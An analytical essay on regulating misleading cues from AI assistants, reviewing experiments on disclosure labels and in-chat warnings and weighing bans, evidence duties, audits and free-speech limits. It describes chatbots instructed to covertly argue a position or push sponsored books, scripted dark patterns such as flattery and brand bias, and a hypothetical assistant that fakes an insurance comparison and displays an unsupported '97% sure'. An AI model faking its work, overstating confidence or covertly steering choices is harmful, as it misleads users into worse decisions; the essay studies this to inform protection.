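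The published version, *Machines vs. Humans*, covers more than 6,200 customers. Undisclosed bots sold as well as proficient workers did, but revealing the bot at the start cut purchases by more than 79.7%. Customers who knew about the bot thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it was just as competent. The disclosure may have put people off a good service, or they may not have wanted to buy from a machine.

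People who already know they are talking to an AI learn nothing from a disclosure notice. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults discuss a political issue with a chatbot that argued for one side. One group saw no notice, another saw a prominent "AI-generated" label, and a third saw the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, which were to argue for a specified position and hide its aim.

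Support for the chatbot's position rose by 12.6 points out of 100 among people who saw no notice and by 13.1 points among those who saw the label. At least 98% of each group knew they had talked to an AI, which probably explains why the label made no difference. Among people who saw the instructions, support rose by only 6.3 points.

Halving the effect is impressive for a notice, but it did not eliminate the effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that the benefit may fade as people get used to such notices. They add that a company could write a misleading notice, so they want disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

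A notice about commercial aims did much less in a shopping experiment. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a real catalogue. The researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. When a search page placed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one, about what chance would produce. When a chatbot was told to promote them, 61.2% did. Warning people in advance and labelling the books "Sponsored" lowered this only to 55.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

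Participants do not seem to have taken in the labels. They could keep their book or exchange it for a $1 bonus. When the researchers later explained the promotion and let them choose again, the share who kept the book fell by about five percentage points, even among those who had seen the labels throughout.

The two experiments are hard to compare directly, but two differences may help explain the results. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed people the chatbot's instructions, while the word "Sponsored" only hints at them. The sponsored books were also chosen at random, so readers lost little by accepting one. A traveller has more to lose from a bad insurance policy and might pay more attention to a label. Still, disclosing the instruction itself would be safer: "We told this assistant to recommend policy A because the insurer pays us."

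### Accuracy warnings and confidence displays

A good accuracy warning makes people reject wrong advice but not right advice. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested whether warnings do this, with 400 people. Each participant answered two logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered alone first, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers deliberately gave bad advice about as often as good advice.

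Some participants saw the advice unchanged. For others, the researchers did one of three things:

- added a standing notice that began "Remember to verify this information";
- highlighted in red or pink the words that the model had been least sure of; or
- left out the final answer, so that people had to work it out from the explanation.

Bo and colleagues scored each version by dividing the rate at which people followed helpful advice by the rate at which they followed unhelpful advice. If people follow 60% of the helpful advice and 40% of the unhelpful advice, the score is 1.5. If they cannot tell the two apart, the score is 1.

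Only the standing notice raised the score significantly, and only on the LSAT questions, not on the jars. Highlighting uncertain words and leaving out the answer tended to make people follow both good and bad advice less. None of the three changes significantly improved people's final answers.

This result supports standing notices more than most critics would expect, but it is based on only two LSAT questions and on people who had just seen the notice for the first time. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that users may learn to ignore it.

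A notice might even make an assistant seem more trustworthy. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) surveyed 52 people and found that some took AI disclaimers as signs of honesty rather than as warnings. One respondent felt more confident because the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations. But the survey is weak evidence. People who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, so some may have misunderstood the question.

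Unlike a standing notice, a confidence display can differ from one answer to the next. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people were better at judging answers when the wording matched the model's internal confidence. Red highlighting was probably harder to use because it marked words the model was uncertain about, which can include unusual words in a correct answer.

A published calibration record could increase trust. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2025) cites earlier studies in which information about a system's accuracy made people rely on it more. That is good if the assistant is reliable enough to justify it. But an average that included thousands of easy questions could make a traveller too confident about a difficult insurance recommendation, so the record would need separate figures for different kinds of task.

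### Warnings during the conversation

Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested warnings that appear at the moment of manipulation. Their tool, AI Watchdog, puts a cartoon dog beside the chat window. A separate AI model checks each exchange for five dark patterns, including flattery and brand bias. When it detects one, the dog barks and the screen displays a question for the user to consider.

In the experiment, 150 Americans used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. The researchers had scripted dark patterns into 10 of its 28 replies. They divided participants into five groups of 30 and measured how often people followed the manipulative recommendations.

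| Protection | Recommendations followed |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing on dark patterns beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing plus a writing exercise | 59.3% |
| Warnings that users could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warnings that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the dismissible warnings made a statistically significant difference, although the groups of 30 were too small to rule out a benefit from the briefings. In one decision between two real hotels, the chatbot favoured the one with lower ratings and a higher price. Half of the unprotected group chose it, compared with 13% of the group that saw dismissible warnings.

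The warnings did not make people noticeably better at recognising manipulation. Participants could flag any suspicious reply, but 80% of them never flagged a manipulative one. The dog that gave the warnings also barked at about 4 of the 18 replies that the researchers had scripted as neutral. The warnings may therefore have worked partly by making people wary of everything the chatbot suggested. The experiment did not test this by giving another group warnings at random.

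AI Watchdog reads the conversation and not the company's logs, so it would not expose a faked insurance comparison. A similar tool could flag an unprompted "97% sure", but it would have no data on how often such answers were right. It would also be odd for a law to make a company display warnings about its own false cues when the company could remove them. Tools like this make more sense as independent protection against manipulation that a company denies or has not noticed.

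### The general case against mandatory disclosure

The best-known critics of mandatory disclosure are the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, who made their case in a 2011 article and a 2014 book, *More Than You Wanted to Know*. They argue that disclosure rules rarely work because lawmakers must choose the right information, companies must present it properly, and people must read it, understand it and use it well. People have good reason to ignore most notices, since reading them all would take far too long, and each new notice draws attention away from the others. An assistant that displayed all five notices in the first table, plus an advertising label and a reminder that it is an AI, would illustrate the problem.

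One reply is that a disclosure can work even if most customers ignore it. Richard Craswell, another law professor, distinguishes disclosures that help people choose among existing products from those that encourage sellers to improve their products. A calibration record could encourage improvement. Few travellers would look it up, but journalists and consumer groups could use it to compare assistants, and a company whose assistant was right only 72% of the time when it said it was "95% sure" would have a reason to correct the mismatch.

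In the experiments, the "Sponsored" labels failed, as Ben-Shahar and Schneider would expect, but the notice that revealed the chatbot's instructions had a large effect. Their argument is stronger against standing notices, which people see constantly and can rarely act on, than against a short, specific notice shown when people are making a decision.

### What makes a disclosure "clear and conspicuous"?

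The FTC requires disclosures to be "clear and conspicuous". The FTC's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) define this as difficult to miss and easy for ordinary consumers to understand. The definition applies to endorsements, but its details are useful for AI assistants too:

- An online disclosure should be unavoidable. If people can see a claim without clicking on anything, hiding the disclosure behind a link labelled "more" is not enough.
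- A spoken claim needs a spoken disclosure, so a voice assistant could not rely on a notice in its app.
- Nothing else in the message should contradict the disclosure.

The FTC's *.com Disclosures* (2013), a guide by the agency's staff, adds that a disclosure should appear as close as possible to the claim and before the customer decides to buy. The staff's ultimate test is whether people actually receive the information. A company would struggle to defend a notice by pointing to its large print if the company's own research showed that most users missed it.

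A notice may not be enough even if everyone reads it. The staff explain that a disclosure can qualify a claim but "cannot cure a false claim". If the two contradict each other, the company has to change the claim. Suppose the insurance assistant displays "Comparing 214 policies" and later adds "We compare policies from 12 insurers, not the whole market". If it really compared 214 policies from those insurers, the notice usefully tells users that the comparison left out part of the market. If it compared none, the claim would be false whatever the notice said.

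This rule makes sense because the FTC judges the net impression. By the time the traveller reads "we checked one policy", they have watched a comparison for 20 seconds and seen "97% sure". They may miss the correction, or read it and not know which statement to believe. The FTC takes the same approach in its proposed statement on AI accuracy. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit (2026), a smaller, later disclosure would not cure a prominent misrepresentation, and showing a notice once before moving it to the fine print would probably not be enough.

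### Which cues can disclosure correct?

Disclosure works best for cues that are true but incomplete. If an assistant switches a subscriber to a weaker model, it can label the answer with that model's name. If it searched only part of the market, it can say how much it searched. Both facts are specific, easy for the company to check, and useful to customers when they see them.

Disclosure only partly works for reasoning summaries. The label "This is a summary" corrects users' belief that they are reading the model's full reasoning. It does not help if the summary leaves out a payment from an insurer, and it would make invented reasoning more misleading by implying that there was real reasoning to summarise.

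Decorative animations do not need labels, which would only distract users from notices that matter. An artificial pause is different if the company added it to make answers seem more thoughtful. Few companies would want to tell users that, so a duty to disclose the purpose of a pause would work mainly by persuading companies to remove the pause.

Disclosure can't fix faked comparisons or invented percentages. The company should run the comparison or delete the message about it, and remove any percentage that no calculation or test supports. If a percentage has some basis but is too high, a published accuracy record can reveal the error. Correcting the number helps the user more, because a traveller who sees "97% sure" beside "right 72% of the time" has to work out which figure to use.

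A confident tone is harder to correct with disclosure because it runs through the whole answer. A notice under the chat box is too general, and a warning after every sentence would make the assistant annoying to use. The company would do better to change the wording of uncertain answers, for example from "Policy A is the best choice" to "Policy A looks good, but I haven't checked its medical cover".

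## What could a prohibition say, and would it survive challenge?

To stop false cues, lawmakers could issue guidance on existing law, ban a specific practice, require companies to have evidence for their cues, or require them to test the cues and keep records. Each option would treat the travel-insurance example differently. In the United States, companies could challenge any of them on free-speech grounds, and the narrowest rules would have the best chance of surviving.

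### Guidance on existing law

A regulator could explain how a general ban on misleading practices applies to assistants, as Britain's CMA has done for AI agents. The key sentence might read: "When an assistant displays a statement about its own work or reliability, the company that offers the assistant is making that claim, whoever or whatever wrote it."

This would answer the main question in variant 3, where the model wrote "97% sure" unprompted. Utah's AI law contains a similar idea. According to *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026), it stops businesses from "blaming" AI for harmful statements. The insurance company could still defend the number by showing it was well calibrated.

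The regulator would also have to show that the cue was likely to affect a decision. That requirement protects harmless design, because hardly anyone chooses an insurer because of a loading animation or a "let me think". The guidance would therefore need only one exemption, for conversational filler. The guidance's main weaknesses are that it does not bind courts and gives the regulator no new evidence.

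### A blacklist entry

A legislature could ban faked work: "A company must not state or depict that its assistant has carried out a specific search, comparison or check if the assistant has not done so." A regulator could prove a violation from the assistant's logs alone, without showing any effect on customers.

The word "specific" matters because a ban on "any display of work that the assistant did not do" could cover a loading animation that runs for half a second after the answer is ready. But under the narrower wording, a company could probably escape the entry by replacing "Comparing 214 policies" with "Finding your best match", though perhaps not the general ban.

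The entry would need an exemption for technical failures. If three insurers' websites stop responding and the assistant compares 211 policies instead of 214, the company should be exempt as long as it corrects the number when it gives the answer. The entry would also need an exemption for fiction, since a user may ask an assistant to play a detective who claims to have checked the files.

In the United States, the FTC could adopt such an entry as a formal rule. A company that knowingly broke it could face a civil penalty for a first offence, which Section 5 alone does not allow. However, the FTC must have reason to believe that a practice is "prevalent" before it proposes such a rule, and researchers have not yet found a major assistant that was designed to fake effort. Congress or a state legislature could act without evidence of prevalence.

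### A duty to hold evidence

The third rule would cover claims about an assistant's confidence as well as its work: "A company must not display a specific claim about how its assistant produced an answer, or how likely the answer is to be right, unless it already holds evidence for the claim." American advertisers already need a reasonable basis for objective claims, and this rule would remove any doubt about whether that requirement applies to what an assistant writes.

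The DSA Observatory brief supports shifting the burden of proof in this way. It argues that traders should have to explain a suspicious practice and disclose the relevant evidence, because a service's architecture may hide the unfairness. Dickinson cites the legal scholar Lauren Willis, who warns of an "impossible burden of proof" if agencies must show exactly how machine-made, personalised messages deceived each consumer. The evidence duty goes further than the brief's proposal because it would apply before anyone suspected a practice.

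The rule could also penalise honest companies. For example, a small app might display "Searching the web" during a real search but keep no record of it. The rule should therefore accept the app's code as evidence if the code displays the message only when a search starts. It should also exempt obvious politeness, such as "I'm 100% sure you'll love Lisbon", and figures that the assistant quotes from a named source, such as a 70% chance of rain.

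### A duty to test, log and allow audits

The last rule would require companies to produce evidence about their cues rather than ban any: "A company whose assistant has more than one million monthly users must test whether its cues match the assistant's work and accuracy, keep for one year the records needed to check those cues, and give the regulator access to the test results and records."

A regulator could use the records to prove a case under the general ban. The tests would also show the company how often its assistant's "97% sure" answers were right, so the company could not later claim it didn't know.

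Companies may do such tests badly if they can choose what to test. The DSA Observatory brief reports that in three rounds of risk assessments under the EU's Digital Services Act, platforms largely avoided examining their own interface designs. A better rule would specify the measurements, such as the share of "Searching the web" messages that accompany a real search. It should exempt animations without words. It should also leave out the text of conversations unless the regulator shows why it needs that text.

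The table compares the four rules before any exemptions.

| Rule | Variant 1: faked comparison, poor policy | Variant 2: faked comparison, best policy | Variant 3: real comparison, unprompted "97% sure" | What escapes | Harmless design at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Unlawful | Unlawful, though customers may have little to recover | Unlawful if the figure is misleading | Most silent pauses | Very little |
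| Blacklist entry | Comparison banned, 97% not | Same as variant 1 | Not banned | Vague phrases, pauses and false confidence | A comparison that missed a few policies |
| Evidence duty | Both claims banned | Both claims banned | Banned unless tests support the figure | Pauses and a confident tone | True messages without records |
| Testing and audit | Exposed but not banned | Exposed but not banned | Measured but not banned | Cues in smaller assistants | Loading animations that would need pointless records |

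### Costs and objections

A company facing penalties for unjustified confidence might train its assistant to hedge everything. If every answer came with "I may be wrong", users could no longer tell a doubtful answer from a reliable one. The blacklist entry would not create this problem because it does not cover confidence. The evidence duty might, but a regulator could also treat needless doubt as an error, since "I'm probably wrong" misleads people if the answers it accompanies are right 95% of the time. The rule could also accept any figure within, say, five percentage points of the tested accuracy, so companies would have little to fear from giving an honest number.

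Companies might also hide their assistants' reasoning to avoid liability for it. That would be a loss, because in the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the full reasoning accepted more right answers and no more wrong ones. The blacklist entry limits this risk by covering only specific claims that work was done. An invented passage about checking a policy's medical cover would violate it, but a reasoning text that omitted some influence on the answer would not. The evidence duty is broader, so it should include a safe harbour for companies that display the reasoning unedited or summarise it by a method they have tested.

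Keeping logs should be cheap for small developers. An app that handles a million conversations a month, with five tool calls in each and 200 bytes to record each call, would produce one gigabyte of logs a month. Testing confidence costs much more, because someone has to decide which policy was best for each of several hundred travellers. A size threshold for testing is therefore reasonable. Small companies need no exemption from the ban on faked work, since they can comply by deleting a message.

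The most serious objection is that existing law is enough. Dickinson argues that its core principles have not changed and already cover misleading interfaces. States are already using their existing powers. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) describes Kentucky's suit against Character Technologies as the first by a state over an AI chatbot. Florida has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT. In *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, Calvert (2026) expects other plaintiffs to use that suit as a model, whether or not Florida wins.

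This objection is largely right about variants 1 and 2, which general bans on deception already cover. But such bans work best when someone notices the harm. A traveller who buys the wrong policy after a fake comparison may never suspect anything, so nobody complains or asks for the logs. The objection is therefore stronger against another ban than against a duty to keep records.

### Free-speech limits in the United States

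The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts laws on speech, but it protects some kinds of speech less than others. In *Central Hudson* (1980), the Supreme Court held that misleading commercial speech, such as a false advertisement, has no protection. The government may restrict truthful commercial speech about a lawful activity only if the restriction directly advances a substantial government interest and goes no further than necessary.

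A company would therefore have little chance of defending a false "Comparing 214 policies" message as free speech. It might argue that a message inside a product is not commercial speech, but this message helps sell insurance. A false "Checking 50 sources" message above a free homework answer is less clearly commercial, but a court would probably still have little sympathy for a company that claimed a right to misdescribe its own service.

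Disclosure rules face an easier test. *Zauderer* (1985) concerned an Ohio lawyer's advertisement that promised clients they would owe no legal fees if they lost, but didn't mention that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court ruled that a state can require advertisers to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. A disclosure such as "We checked one policy" should pass easily. A published accuracy record might also pass if the scoring method were neutral. A compulsory warning that "AI advice is unreliable" would be much riskier because many companies would dispute it.

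Wider restrictions face stricter review. If a law targets speech because of its content, the government usually has to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A ban on assistants that sound "more certain than the evidence warrants" would cover answers about vaccines, elections and history, and officials would have to decide what the evidence warranted. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, object to the FTC's accuracy proposal because the government may not make itself the "arbiter of truth", and the same objection would apply to this ban.

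It applies much less to a rule about the assistant's own work. Fentonmiller, writing for Techdirt, calls steering a model's answers protected editing, but he thinks the FTC was right to act against DoNotPay's claims about its "robot lawyer".

### Is a chatbot's output speech?

Courts have not settled whether the First Amendment protects generated text. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the suit over a teenager's death, Judge Anne Conway accepted in May 2025 that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech. But at that stage she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech. She relied partly on a Supreme Court opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a platform still makes an expressive choice when it leaves decisions about content to a language model.

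Conway also let the mother pursue her claim that the company had misled users into believing some characters were real people, including mental-health professionals. The case settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the decision.

A Georgia court took a different approach in *Walters v. OpenAI*, decided in May 2025. A radio host sued for defamation after ChatGPT invented a story that he was an embezzler. Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI, partly because the host could not show that the company had been negligent. As Dobson Santiago explains in *The Listener's First Amendment*, Cason applied the usual rules for publishers without deciding whether the output was speech.

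Critics of the Garcia decision think chatbot output should count as speech. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argues that the ruling "misses the mark", and TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) warns that governments could use control over AI to distort people's understanding of the world. Dobson Santiago would ask what users have a right to read instead of whether a machine can speak. The Supreme Court once struck down a law that required Americans to request foreign communist propaganda before it could be delivered to them. The recipients won by asserting their own rights, although the foreign governments that sent it may have had none.

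Dobson Santiago would still let the law regulate how a company builds a system, but admits that a chatbot's design and its content are often the same thing. That overlap is a serious problem for rules on how certain an assistant may sound.

More rulings may come soon. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports on a group of suits before a San Francisco court. In another case, the widow of a man killed in a shooting at Florida State University argues that OpenAI cannot use the First Amendment as a defense (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). Until courts decide, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) advises policymakers to assume that AI models have a high level of protection, but adds that courts allow content-neutral rules for software.

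Whether the message counts as speech would probably make no difference to the fake insurance comparison. If it is not speech, the First Amendment does not protect it, and if it is, it is misleading commercial speech, which the First Amendment does not protect either. The question matters more for a confident tone in an ordinary conversation, where nobody is selling anything.

### What courts have said about design rules

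The best guide to how judges might treat a rule on cues is a series of cases brought by NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta. In one of them, a federal appeals court ruled in March 2026 on California's design code for online services that children are likely to use. The code bans dark patterns that lead children to do anything the company has reason to know is "materially detrimental" to their health or well-being.

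In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026), the Ninth Circuit kept California's dark-pattern ban on hold because it was probably too vague. The prohibited harm could be anything from financial exploitation to lost sleep or hurt feelings, and a company with millions of young users could be liable for one child's reaction. California's definition of "dark pattern" did not help companies work out which harms counted.

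The privacy group EPIC argues in *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity* that the court objected only to certain terms, which California could remove while keeping the ban on manipulation. EPIC notes that newer codes in Vermont, Nebraska and South Carolina do not use those terms. The blacklist entry on faked work should be even safer, because a company can check its own logs to see whether a comparison took place. A ban on "manipulative pauses" would be much easier to attack as vague.

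The decision also makes it harder to strike down a whole law at once. NetChoice had to describe the full range of businesses that the code covered and show that the code's unconstitutional applications substantially outweighed its constitutional ones. It had concentrated on companies that publish content, although California argued that the code could also apply to ride-hailing and ticketing apps. A law on false cues would cover both hotel-booking assistants and chatbots that discuss politics. A company could still challenge the law as it applied to its own product.

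In an earlier ruling, in 2024, the same judges blocked a part of the California code that required companies to report on risks to children, because it made the companies consider the content on their services. The testing and audit rule could face the same challenge if it asked companies for opinions, such as whether their assistant manipulates users. It would be safer to ask for counts, such as how many "Searching the web" messages accompanied a search.

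Courts have been more receptive to California's separate law on addictive feeds for minors. The Ninth Circuit upheld most of it in September 2025 but blocked a requirement to hide "like" counts by default, so displaying a number can be protected speech. *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a district judge again refused to block the law in August 2026 and described personalised feeds as a "mirror" of users' interests. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) objects that the ruling protects a platform's decision to block speech but not its decision to recommend it.

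Even if the "mirror" reasoning survives, it may not help regulators much with assistants. A feed selects posts that other people wrote, while an assistant composes its own sentences. Courts also give states more room to protect children than adults. Still, Johnson (2026), in *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws*, finds lessons in the two California cases for lawmakers drafting new rules. (She filed a brief in support of the design code.)

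A popular aim does not protect a badly drafted ban from legal challenge. Minnesota has banned "nudification" technology, which alters pictures to make people appear naked, and xAI has sued to block the law. Techdirt condemns these apps but calls the law "ridiculously overbroad". A law against false cues could also be too broad if it banned "simulated thinking", which might cover a novelist's chatbot character or the words "let me think".

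### Limits on an EU rule

An EU rule would probably face fewer free-speech difficulties. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects expression and the freedom to run a business, but it allows proportionate limits on both. A ban on false statements about a company's own service should meet that standard, but requiring every small app to keep detailed logs might not. If the Commission added an outright ban through delegated acts under the DFA, it could not change the law's essential elements.

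National governments have less freedom under the current directive, the UCPD, because it sets the maximum level of protection as well as the minimum. In 2009 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Belgium could not keep a general ban on combined offers, since the practice was not on the directive's blacklist. For the same reason, Italy could not add its own general entry on faked comparisons. But the directive does allow stricter national rules for financial services, including insurance. Italy could therefore ban faked comparisons of travel insurance now, but blacklisting faked comparisons of hotels would require new EU legislation.
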